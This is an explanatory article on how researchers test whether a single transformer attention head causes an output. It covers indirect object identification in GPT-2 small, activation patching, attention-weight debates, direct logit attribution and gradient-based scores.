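# Did This Attention Head Cause This Output? Causal Attribution to Single Components of a Transformer

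## What an attention head does, and what it could mean for one to cause an output

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Given some text, it computes a score for every word that could come next. Many small components contribute to these scores, and attention heads are the ones that carry information between positions in the text. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments because it is so small, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, often report that one head "caused" an output or "is responsible for" it. Whether such a claim is true, or even definite enough to be true, depends on how the head connects to the rest of the network and on choices that researchers usually don't state when they make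 the claim.

### From a sentence to a set of scores

Much of the work on single heads uses one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and examined its scores for the next word. The sensible continuation is "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI). Mary is the indirect object, and John, whose name appears twice, is the subject. They generated the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and things.

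The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, with the token's position mixed in. Each position then has its own running sum of vectors, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. Components don't overwrite the stream, though a later one can cancel an earlier one's output by adding its negative.

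A layer runs its attention heads first, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. At the last token of the IOI prompt, "to", the stream starts out with nothing about Mary in it, so whatever information the model uses there to prefer "Mary" must have arrived through at least one head. We know this from the design alone, but we can't tell from the design which heads carried the information.

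After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the stream at the final position, and a matrix converts it into one number, called a logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities. For IOI the usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Because of the exponential, this difference determines the ratio of the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of the prompts, and its average probability was 49 percent.

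### The output of one head

Take one head, and let xⱼ stand for the residual stream at position j when it reaches the head's layer. Training has fixed four matrices for this head, known as Q, K, V and O (query, key, value and output). Elhage and colleagues break the head's work into three steps:

1. Compute a value vector for each position: vⱼ = V xⱼ.
2. For the position i that is to receive information, take a weighted sum of those values: rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
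3. Project the sum back to the width of the residual stream: hᵢ = O rᵢ.

In one line, the head adds this vector to the stream at position i:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (O V xⱼ)

The numbers Aᵢⱼ are the attention weights. In the standard form, which Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, set out, they come from matching a query at the receiving position against a key at every position it can draw on:

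Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one. In a model like GPT-2 a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

In this formula, the weights A determine where the head reads from, and the product O V determines what it writes, given what it reads. If a head at the final token puts a weight of 0.9 on the position of "Mary" and 0.1 on the first "John", its output is 0.9 times O V applied to the stream at "Mary", plus 0.1 times O V applied to the stream at "John". If O V turns a name's vector into something that raises the logit of the same name, this head strongly raises the logit of "Mary". With the same attention weights, the head would add nothing directly to the name scores if O V produced a vector that the output matrix doesn't convert into name logits. By a middle layer, earlier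 heads have also added to xⱼ, so a head that reads from the position of "Mary" may be picking up something other than the word itself.

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Elhage and colleagues show that this sum is equivalent to the usual textbook presentation, which stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. This structure makes experiments on single heads possible because, as Kadem and Zheng point out, a researcher can disable one head while the others go on working. Disabling a head doesn't affect the other heads in its layer, but every later layer computes from a stream that contains the head's output and will compute something different if that output changes.

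### The network as a causal graph

Trained networks are unusually well suited to studying causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes them as complete causal graphs, in which the nodes are components such as heads and the edges are the connections between them. Together, the nodes and edges fully account for how an input becomes an output. A researcher can read any variable or set it to any value, and rerunning a prompt without changes gives the same logits, apart from rounding differences between machines. In medicine, by contrast, a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same morning.

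An intervention sets a variable to a value the experimenter chooses, and the rest of the computation then runs with that value. For a head, this usually means overwriting hᵢ with another vector.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, and *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies his scheme to language models. Questions about association concern correlations in runs that nobody has altered, such as whether the logit difference across many IOI prompts is larger when the head gives more weight to "Mary". Questions about intervention concern how the output changes, typically on average, when someone alters the head. Counterfactual questions concern a particular run that has already happened, such as whether the model, having favoured "Mary" on this prompt, would still have done so if the head's output had been different.

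Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. A head might attend heavily to "Mary" in every successful run without affecting the output, because some earlier component causes both the attention and the success. An intervention that lowers the logit difference by 1 on average may not lower it at all on a particular prompt. Researchers also use "counterfactual" in different senses. Mueller applies it to any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input, which covers every intervention. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, object that the field uses the word loosely and reserve it for Pearl's third level.

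Their stricter usage matters when the "output" is a word that the model produced. The model computes its logits from the prompt without randomness, but a chatbot normally draws its next word at random according to the probabilities. With "Mary" at 49 percent, the untouched model would produce something else about half the time. If a researcher overwrites a head, runs the model again and gets "John", the change may come entirely from the new random draw. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore treat the draw as a fixed rule plus noise, where the model adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. They then infer which random numbers could have led to the observed word and hold those fixed while they change the model.

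This works only if we assume a particular description of the random draw, because two descriptions can agree on the result of every possible intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a given case. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also objects that token-level counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the word that in fact came out. Judging heads this way would therefore tend to make each one seem a little less decisive.

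Most research on heads avoids the problem by measuring logits without sampling a word. A counterfactual about a single prompt then seems directly computable, but Joshi and colleagues hold that swapping a head's output yields only interventional evidence. They argue that a true counterfactual requires first inferring the hidden factors behind the observed run and then keeping them fixed. This seems too strict for a claim about one head's output vector and the logits on one prompt, because the prompt and the weights are known and no hidden factors remain to infer. Their objection is stronger when the claim is about something that is not itself a variable in the network, such as "the information that John is the giver". Researchers must then specify which vectors carry that information, and they can't determine this by rerunning the model. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open research question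 when interventional and counterfactual answers coincide in transformers.

### What "did this head cause this output?" leaves out

So the graph will answer any question about a head that someone states in full. Here is one. Take the prompt about Mary, John and the store. Replace the output of head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero) at the last token with the output it gives there when the sentence contains three unrelated names, and let every later component recompute. By how much does the logit difference fall? In symbols, with x for the prompt, h for the head's output and c for the replacement:

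effect = LD(x) − LD(x with h set to c)

Five choices went into that question, and changing any of them can change the answer.

One candidate for the cause is a head at a particular token position, since a head runs at every position in the prompt and may matter at only one. Wang and colleagues credit 26 heads with indirect object identification (IOI), which is 18 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small but 1.1 percent of the pairs of head and position.

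Another is the contrast c, the vector that replaces the head's output. The everyday but-for test for a cause, familiar from law, asks whether the model's output would have happened without the head. Applying that test to a head requires choosing a replacement vector, because the residual stream is a sum and some vector has to take the head's place in it. Zero is one choice, but Wang and colleagues call it arbitrary, since later components may have come to rely on the head's average output.

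Two contrasts for the IOI prompt show that the choice of contrast can change whether a head appears to matter. The first changes who does the giving: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is now "John". The second uses three different names, say Alice and Bob in the first clause and Charlie in the second, so there is no right answer. Suppose that a head writes only one piece of information at the second-clause name, which is whether that name has occurred before. Its output is the same under the first contrast, because Mary has occurred before just as John had, so swapping that output into the original run changes nothing and the head appears irrelevant. Under the second contrast its output does change, since Charlie is new, and swapping it in may collapse the logit difference. Both results are correct, because the first experiment tests whether the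 head helps the model tell which name is repeated, while the second tests whether it contributes anything that depends on a name being repeated at all.

Results for real heads also depend on how the prompt is altered. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, altered 500 IOI prompts by either replacing the second "John" with "Mary" or adding random noise to that token's vector. They then copied one head's original output at a time into the altered run and flagged the heads whose effect on the probability of the right name stood out from the rest. With the name replaced, they flagged one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues say copy the answer, and neither of the two said to detect repeated names. With noise, they flagged none of the copying heads and one of the repetition detectors. They prefer replacing the name because they suspect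 that noise gives the model inputs unlike any it normally meets and breaks its internal workings.

The measure of the output also has to be specified. Using the same name replacement, Zhang and Nanda flagged only one of the two heads said to push against the right answer when they measured probability, but both when they measured logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that probability can mislead because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference, which is also unaffected by components that raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally. Even whether GPT-2 small can do the task depends on the measure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy, while Wang and colleagues found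 the right name ahead of the wrong one on 99.3 percent of prompts. The prompts differed, but accuracy also normally requires the right word to rank first in the whole vocabulary, and "Mary" can rank above "John" while "the" ranks above both.

A causal claim can also cover one prompt or many. A single-case claim says that the head made a difference on a particular prompt, while a general claim gives its average effect over a stated set of prompts. The average can hide effects on individual prompts. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero even though it matters on every prompt. A striking effect on one prompt is also weak evidence of what the head does on another. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that results from swapping activations hold for the prompts tested and don't establish how the model behaves on others.

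Finally, the researcher has to specify whether later components may respond to a change in the head's output. If the researcher freezes everything after the head at its values from the original run, the head's output reaches the logits only through its own term in the sum, and the measured effect is the direct effect. If everything later recomputes, the measured effect is the total effect. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head adds 1.5 more than usual when the first head's contribution is removed. The direct effect is 2 and the total effect is 0.5, and both are correct. The definition of "direct" also varies between papers. Wang and colleagues, for example, freeze the other attention heads but let the MLPs recompute.

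### Making a difference and computing something

Once all five are settled, the answer is a number that measures how much difference the head made. People usually also want to know what the head computes, and they can't learn that from the size of the difference alone. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the stream on every prompt. Later layers may depend on that vector so heavily that setting it to zero ruins the model's answers. The head then makes a difference to "Mary" on this prompt, and to the answers on all the others, even though it carries no information about Mary, John or who gave what to whom. Joshi and colleagues use head 9.6 to make a related point. They argue that if replacing its output shifts the model's answer, this supports the claim that intervening on the head changes IOI behaviour under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the head is the IOI mechanism, since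 other routes to the same answer may exist.

Several contrasts together can narrow down what a head computes. Heimersheim and Nanda list ways of altering an IOI prompt that each change some properties and leave others alone. In the original sentence the answer is "Mary", and it is the first name mentioned. Compare an imaginary head that carries the answer's name with one that carries only its place in the order:

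| Names in the altered prompt | Answer | Head carrying the name | Head carrying the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | John, mentioned second | output changes | output changes |
| John and Mary … Mary | John, mentioned first | output changes | output stays the same |
| John and Mary … John | Mary, mentioned second | output stays the same | output changes |

The first alteration does not distinguish these two heads, but either of the others does. The pattern in the last column is some evidence that a head tracks place, at least in sentences built like these. The same head could be doing something else in a newspaper article, where three people may be giving things to one another and some are referred to only as "she".

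## Evidence from watching a head: attention patterns and correlations

The easiest way to study a head is to run the model unaltered and record what the head does. Researchers can plot its attention weights over a sentence, or check across many prompts whether its activity rises and falls with the logit difference. Early studies of transformers often did this. Kadem and Zheng recount that some heads linked verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake") and others linked pronouns to the people they referred to. In Pearl's scheme, these observations are only evidence about association, though many people took the patterns as explanations of the output because they looked so sensible.

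### How a head can track an output without producing it

Imagine a model doing the IOI task. A component in an early layer writes a signal into the residual stream, and the signal is strong when John is clearly the repeated name. A later MLP reads the signal and raises the logit of "Mary" over "John" by the same amount. A head also reads the signal and puts more attention on "Mary" when it is strong, but the head's own output points in a direction that affects neither the name logits nor any later component. Say the head's weight on "Mary" is 0.2 times the signal, and the rest of the model adds or subtracts 0.5 depending on the prompt:

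| Prompt | Early signal | Head's weight on "Mary" | Logit difference | Logit difference without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The correlation between the head's weight and the logit difference is 0.91. The effect of removing the head is zero on every prompt.

Statisticians call this confounding, where a common cause drives two things and makes them look connected. The usual remedy without an experiment is to compare cases in which the common cause takes the same value. That fails here however many prompts we collect, because the head's weight is always exactly 0.2 times the signal, so no two prompts share a signal and differ in the weight. The relationships in real networks are less simple, but every activation is still a fixed function of the prompt, so the prompt is a common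 cause of them all. The architecture does rule out reverse causation, because the model computes its logits last and they can't influence the head on the same pass.

Chance can also produce a strong correlation, especially when a researcher picks one head out of many. In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) treated tokens as interacting magnetic spins. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they calculated how strongly its output should favour a correct continuation over an incorrect one on 20 factual prompts, then compared the results with the model's actual logit differences. Head 3.5 had the strongest correlation, about −0.70, and they concluded that it consistently pushes against the correct answer.

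This correlation has two problems apart from whether it shows causation. First, the paper reports no correction for having searched 144 heads. By a rough calculation, if 144 independent heads had no relation to the output, the best of them would still reach a correlation this strong on 20 prompts about one time in ten. Second, as the paper describes the method, each head received the raw token embeddings instead of the residual stream it receives in the running model. For a head in layer 3 those are different inputs, so the correlation may not concern what the head writes when the model runs.

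They then removed heads on one prompt, "Lions are carnivores. Cows are", where GPT-2 wrongly ranks "omnivores" above "herbivores" and the logit difference is −0.85. If head 3.5 pushes against the right answer, removing it should raise the logit difference, but the difference fell slightly, to −0.88. Removing head 0.0, which they had chosen as a control because it correlated poorly with the output, lowered it to −1.72, a change about thirty times as large. They still present the removals as confirming a causal link in the abstract, although they call the effect of head 3.5 minimal in the body of the paper.

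On this prompt, Bhattacharjee and Lee's correlations were a poor guide to which of these two heads made a difference. These results come from a single prompt, so they don't show that head 3.5 is generally unimportant. They also don't show what head 0.0 does. Bhattacharjee and Lee suggest that it has a hidden role on this prompt, but it is in the first layer and every later layer receives its output, so removing it may simply have disturbed the whole model.

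### What a large attention weight leaves out

Attention weights are part of the model's computation, so they seem more informative than a bare correlation. But a heat map of attention shows only the weights Aᵢⱼ and leaves out the vectors O V xⱼ that they multiply. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as long.

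Even a large contribution may not affect the output, as in the table above, if later components don't respond to its direction. Some attention weights are also large only because the weights must add up to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. In a sentence with no names, a head that attends to repeated names might put 0.95 on the first token of the text, whose value vector is close to zero. The head then writes almost nothing, but on a heat map it looks the same as a head that is reading something important.

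An attention weight of exactly zero on a position shows that the head moved nothing from it on that prompt. But softmax never gives exactly zero to a position the head can attend to, and ruling out a position with a small weight requires checking the vector it multiplies.

The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a toy model whose attention weights don't always show where information flows. The model has to look up one cell in a memory, given its address. Flipping the bit in the addressed cell changed the output to match about 99.5 percent of the time, while flipping any other cell changed the output about 0.5 percent of the time, so the model reads the right cell. The attention maps showed this when the memory was small, but with a larger memory, the final position barely concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses. The author could still trace the bit through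 the layers by copying parts of the residual stream from one run into another. The data also refuted the hypotheses that one layer refines the lookup and that different heads handle different addresses. This is one person's toy model, but the task has a known right answer, which is rare in this field.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in small two-layer transformers trained on a number theory problem. The models classify elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, as rank 0 or rank 1, which roughly means that the equation has finitely or infinitely many solutions in fractions. Their input is a sequence of 128 numbers computed from the curve, and they are right about 99 percent of the time. Across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads gave more attention to prime-numbered positions than to composite ones. This makes mathematical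 sense because the values at prime positions determine all the others.

To measure each position's effect, Konda took pairs of curves, one of each rank, and copied the residual stream at that position from the rank-0 run into the rank-1 run. The effect is the fraction of the gap in logit difference that this restores, averaged over 200 pairs. In the model that Konda examined most closely, position 31 had the largest effect, 0.034, but the head whose weights Konda lists put less than 0.01 of its attention there. Position 11 received 0.101 of the head's attention, more than any other position listed, but had an effect below 0.01. Some positions were high on both measures, such as position 13, with an effect of 0.031 and attention of 0.095.

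So the attention patterns correctly indicated that primes matter, but were unreliable for identifying which ones. This comparison is loose, though, because the attention figures come from one of the four heads in the first layer, and another head may well attend to position 31. Konda also intervened on positions, not heads, so the experiment doesn't measure how much any one head contributed.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

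Konda presents this mismatch as a new case of an older finding from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which studied text models that were not transformers. Most were BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model predicts from that average. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and treated them as the reason for the prediction.

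Jain and Wallace reasoned that if this were right, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter. They compared the weights with the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change at a word, and with the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, tau was about 0.37 for the gradients and about 0.30 for deletion. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that handles each word separately, tau for the gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the BiLSTM was mixing words together, so that a weight on one position was partly a weight on its neighbours. Earlier heads in a transformer also mix words together, which causes the same problem.

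They also changed the attention weights directly, keeping the rest of the network fixed. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". A very different set highlighted "was" and gave essentially the same prediction, and the median change from shuffling was 0.006. One exception was a model that had to recognise diabetes in hospital records. Shuffling its weights changed the prediction a lot for patients who had diabetes, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

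Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. According to Kadem and Zheng, Serrano and Smith found that attention agreed only weakly with gradients, that removing highly attended words often made little difference, and that removing words with little attention sometimes did great damage.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. The network computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the model, so weights put in by hand may be ones it would never produce. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average review has 179 tokens and the prediction is one number, so it isn't surprising that some other set of 179 weights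 gives the same result. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

They then forced the attention weights to be equal, which barely hurt performance on some tasks. On a news dataset, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model doesn't need attention for a task, we can't use that task to test whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes data the drop was larger, from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points and found that, for some kinds of text, the weights varied a good deal between runs anyway.

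In another test, they gave the BiLSTM's trained attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with those weights, 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.863 with equal weights. So the trained weights contain some useful information about which words matter.

Finally, they successfully trained whole new models to match the original's predictions while using different attention. On film reviews, such a model matched the original's accuracy with attention that was, on average, more than half the maximum possible distance from the original's. The new models' attention weights were usually bad guides for the simpler model, scoring 0.700 on film reviews, but on one medical dataset they did as well as the original weights. A follow-up, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), found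 that the same kind of training did not produce different attention on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Both sides were partly right. Attention in these recurrent models agrees only weakly with other measures of importance, and for some classification tasks very different attention can produce nearly the same predictions. But trained attention is not arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which describes how the model got its answer. Kadem and Zheng credit them with arguing that causal intervention is necessary, which overstates Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument.

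Even if the objection to the shuffling experiments is right, they seem more relevant than the retrained models to the narrower question of what caused an output.

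## Evidence from splitting the output into contributions

Attention maps do not show the vectors that a head adds to the residual stream. Researchers can record these vectors and calculate how far the one at the last token points towards "Mary" and away from "John". This technique, direct logit attribution, scores every head in the model from a single unmodified run.

### How direct logit attribution works

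Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, set out the derivation. For the last token of the prompt it goes like this:

1. The final stream r is the token's starting vector e, plus the output hᵢ of every head, plus the output mₗ of every MLP.
2. The normalisation step divides r by a number S, which measures how large the entries of the stream are. Its other operations are linear, so researchers fold them into the output matrix.
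3. The output matrix has one row for each token. Let d be the row for "Mary" minus the row for "John". Apart from a constant that no head affects, the logit difference is d · r / S.
4. Replacing r with the sum from step 1 gives one term per component:

LD = d · e / S + Σᵢ d · hᵢ / S + Σₗ d · mₗ / S

The term d · hᵢ / S is the head's contribution, which equals its direct effect as long as S stays fixed. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads from, so its contribution splits further into one part per source token, as in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026).

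An invented model has a stream with only two entries, and d = (3, −1). Its final stream is (7, 1), and S, the root mean square of those entries, is 5.

| Component | Vector it adds | Product with d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | (5, 0) | 15 | 3 |
| Head B | (1, −2) | 5 | 1 |
| Head C | (−2, 4) | −10 | −2 |
| MLP | (2, −4) | 10 | 2 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 20 | 4 |

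Head A contributed the most towards "Mary", and head C contributed towards "John". The starting vector contributed nothing because it is perpendicular to d.

The condition about S matters because S depends on every component. If we delete head A's vector and keep S at 5, the logit difference falls by 3, from 4 to 1. If we recompute S for the remaining stream, (2, 1), S shrinks to 1.58. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges the other contributions, so the logit difference falls only to 3.16.

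The error is exaggerated in this example because head A wrote most of the stream, but it can be large in real models too. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared each head's contribution with its direct effect, measured by intervention. In a model with ordinary normalisation, the two differed on average by about 49 percent of the size of the effect. In a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation, they matched exactly.

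### What the contribution of a head leaves out

A contribution measures how strongly a head wrote towards one token over another on a particular run. The method always contrasts the head's output with zero, which is easy to overlook because nobody replaces anything. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case where this matters in a small four-layer model. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", head 0.2 appears to favour "bottom" over "top". When they fed the head 300 different samples of unrelated text, its contribution stayed about the same. They did the same with four other heads that had large contributions, one for each of their test prompts, and those contributions changed a great deal.

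Janiak and colleagues conclude that head 0.2 does not directly contribute to the prediction. This is right if the head's output is compared with its output on other text. Compared with zero, the output does push the prediction towards "bottom", but it would do the same after an unrelated sentence, such as one about football.

A head's contribution also leaves out the head's effect on later components, so it can be misleadingly small. Suppose a head at the second "John" writes, at that position, that the name has occurred before. Its contribution at the last token is exactly zero, because the model computes those logits only from the last token's stream. A later head reads the information, attends to "Mary" and adds 3 to the logit difference. Without the information, the later head would divide its attention equally between the two names and add nothing. Removing the first head therefore lowers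 the logit difference by 3, but direct logit attribution attributes all 3 to the second head.

It can also make a contribution misleadingly large. If a later head cancels most of what the first head wrote, removing the first head has little effect, because the cancelling output disappears too. For example, six of the eight layer 2 heads in the four-layer model together typically remove about 90 percent of head 0.2's output from the stream. When Janiak and colleagues hid head 0.2's output from those six heads, most of it stayed in the stream. On average, the six heads also cancelled about 61 percent of head 0.2's apparent contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions.

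Both errors also occur in larger models. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied language models that make a single sign error in a long calculation, writing a minus where a plus belongs or the reverse. They measured the lead of the sign the model wrote, which is its logit minus the logit of the other sign. They calculated each head's contribution to this lead, then set selected heads to zero. If a head's contribution were its only effect on the lead, setting the head to zero would change the lead by the same amount in the opposite direction.

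| Model, head and task | Contribution | Change in the lead with the head set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, head 36.33, determinants | +2.89 | −0.46, then +0.01 in a repeat |
| Phi-4, head 36.33, integrals | +3.99 | −0.23, then −0.04 in a repeat |
| Mistral-Small-24B, head 38.7, integrals | +0.87 | −0.05 on new problems |
| Gemma-3-27B, head 60.4, integrals | −0.01 | +1.36, then +0.51 on new problems |

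Head 36.33 had the largest contribution of any head that Agarwal and colleagues report, but removing it had almost no effect. They don't trace where its effect went, so we can't say that a later component cancels it. They also don't explain why the repeat gave a different result, which is odd for a deterministic calculation, but every value is far smaller than 2.89. By contrast, head 60.4 in Gemma writes almost nothing towards either sign, yet removing it increases the lead, which they attribute to its influence on later MLPs. Setting control heads with middling contributions to zero together changed the lead by at most 0.02.

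The match can also be poor on individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of individual heads in Pythia-410M, an open research model, with output from unrelated text. Head 20.14 often has a sizeable direct effect, but across 5,000 tokens they saw no clear relation between that effect and the change in the correct token's logit. They attributed the mismatch to later components compensating for the loss.

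### Is this causal evidence or bookkeeping?

The contributions add up to the logit difference because the sum is an algebraic identity, so they would add up even in a network with random weights. The fact that they add up is therefore not evidence that the model works one way rather than another, and it doesn't make the list a complete causal explanation.

Each term does, however, measure the effect of an intervention. Because we know the whole graph, we know without running the experiment that setting head A's output to zero, while holding S and every other component's output fixed, would lower the logit difference by exactly 3. Direct logit attribution is therefore causal evidence about the head's direct effect on one run, compared with an output of zero. It is only a starting point for finding the total effect, which is what most people mean when they ask what would have happened without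 the head.

Splitting the output into contributions also credits whichever component wrote last. If a head identifies the right name and an MLP uses that information to raise the logit for "Mary", the MLP gets the credit. Heads in late layers have fewer components after them, so more of their influence is direct, and a ranking by contribution tends to favour them even when earlier heads matter as much.

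### Gradient scores

Gradients, which Jain and Wallace used to measure sensitivity to single words, can take later components into account. Let ∇LD be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to a head's output. Multiplying it by the output itself gives a score known as gradient times activation:

score = h · ∇LD

The score h · ∇LD estimates how far the logit difference (LD) would fall if the head's output h were zero, assuming that LD changes linearly as the output shrinks to zero. For a comparison output c other than zero, the estimate is (h − c) · ∇LD. If only the output matrix follows the head and S is fixed, the gradient is d / S and the score equals the head's contribution. Otherwise the score includes effects through later heads and MLPs, so it can detect a head that affects LD only through another head. One backward pass gives the scores for all heads, so researchers also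 use them as a fast approximation to swapping outputs between prompts.

The estimate fails where the response is flat. Suppose a head writes a signal of strength s, and a later head uses it to divide its attention between "Mary" and a token that contributes nothing. The later head's weight on "Mary" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and it adds 4 times that weight to the logit difference. At s = 8 the weight is already 0.9997, so a slightly stronger or weaker signal makes almost no difference. The gradient is about 0.0013, and multiplying by 8 gives a score of 0.01. But if the signal were zero, the weight would drop to 0.5 and the logit difference would fall by 2. The score is about two hundred times too small, and the error grows as s increases.

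Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the contrast to the actual output:

score = (h − c) · (average of ∇LD between c and h)

In the example, the gradient is steep while s is small, and its average is 0.25. Multiplying by 8 gives 2, the correct answer. When only one head's output changes and everything after it is recomputed, the formula always gives LD(h) − LD(c), the total effect of replacing h with c. Approximating this number takes many gradient calculations, while one altered run would give it exactly, so there is little reason to use the formula for a single head.

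Researchers can save computation by moving many heads along the line at once, but the scores then give one way of dividing the heads' joint effect rather than the effect of each head alone. In a simple example, two heads each write a signal of 1, and an MLP adds 4 to the logit difference whenever the signals total at least 1, and proportionally less below that. With both heads active the total is 2, where the response is flat, so gradient times activation scores both heads zero. Integrated gradients, moving both signals up from zero together, gives each head a score of 2. Removing either head alone changes nothing, and removing both lowers the logit difference by 4.

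### Checking contribution scores by removing heads

If heads' contributions are a good guide to their causal effects, removing the heads with the highest scores should do more damage than removing other heads. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) ran half of this test on a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are texts written to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. Their influence score multiplies a head's contribution towards "injection" over "benign" by the head's share of its layer's attention output and by that layer's share among all layers.

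They ranked the heads twice, once on attacks the model caught and once on harmless prompts it recognised. Each time, they removed the top six heads by influence score, then the top six by contribution alone, then the top six by share alone. The test set had about 10,000 attacks and 20,000 harmless prompts. A negative number in the table means the model did better after the removal.

| Prompts used for ranking | Ranked by | Fall in F1 | Attacks lost | Harmless prompts lost |
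|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught attacks | Influence score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Caught attacks | Contribution | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Caught attacks | Share | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Harmless prompts | Influence score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Harmless prompts | Contribution | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
| Harmless prompts | Share | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

The table doesn't support Bouger and colleagues' conclusion that their combined score picks out the most decision-critical heads. Removing the heads picked by the combined score did the most damage in the first group, but removing those picked by plain contribution did more in the second. Removing the heads that were supposed to matter for harmless prompts mostly made the model miss attacks. More importantly, they don't report removing six random heads, so we can't tell whether any six would have caused the same small fall in F1 (0.007 to 0.015). The model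 may well have redundant heads, as they suggest, but the result would look similar if the scores were poor.

An older study, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024), did include random heads. It introduced MAPS, which infers a head's function from its weights without running the model. For each pair of tokens, MAPS calculates how strongly the head would promote the second token if given the raw vector of the first. A head counts as a country-to-capital head if, for at least 15 percent of country names, the right capital is among the tokens the head would promote most.

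They then set heads to zero and tested the model on questions that need the relation. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads MAPS identified lowered accuracy by at least 32 percent of its starting value on each of ten relations. Removing the same number of random heads lowered it by at most 13 percent. For capitals, accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.00, compared with 0.95 after removing random heads, and the model did as well as before on unrelated control tasks. The gap between removing identified heads and removing random ones was often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models.

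This is good evidence that the weights reveal something about what groups of heads do. But Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads at a time in Pythia, so a particular head on the list might contribute nothing. They also didn't match the random heads by layer. And we can't determine from the weights alone what a head did on a particular prompt. In Llama-3.1 8B, the MAPS score for turning a word into its last letter had a correlation of 0.67 with the heads' actual output when each head could attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt.

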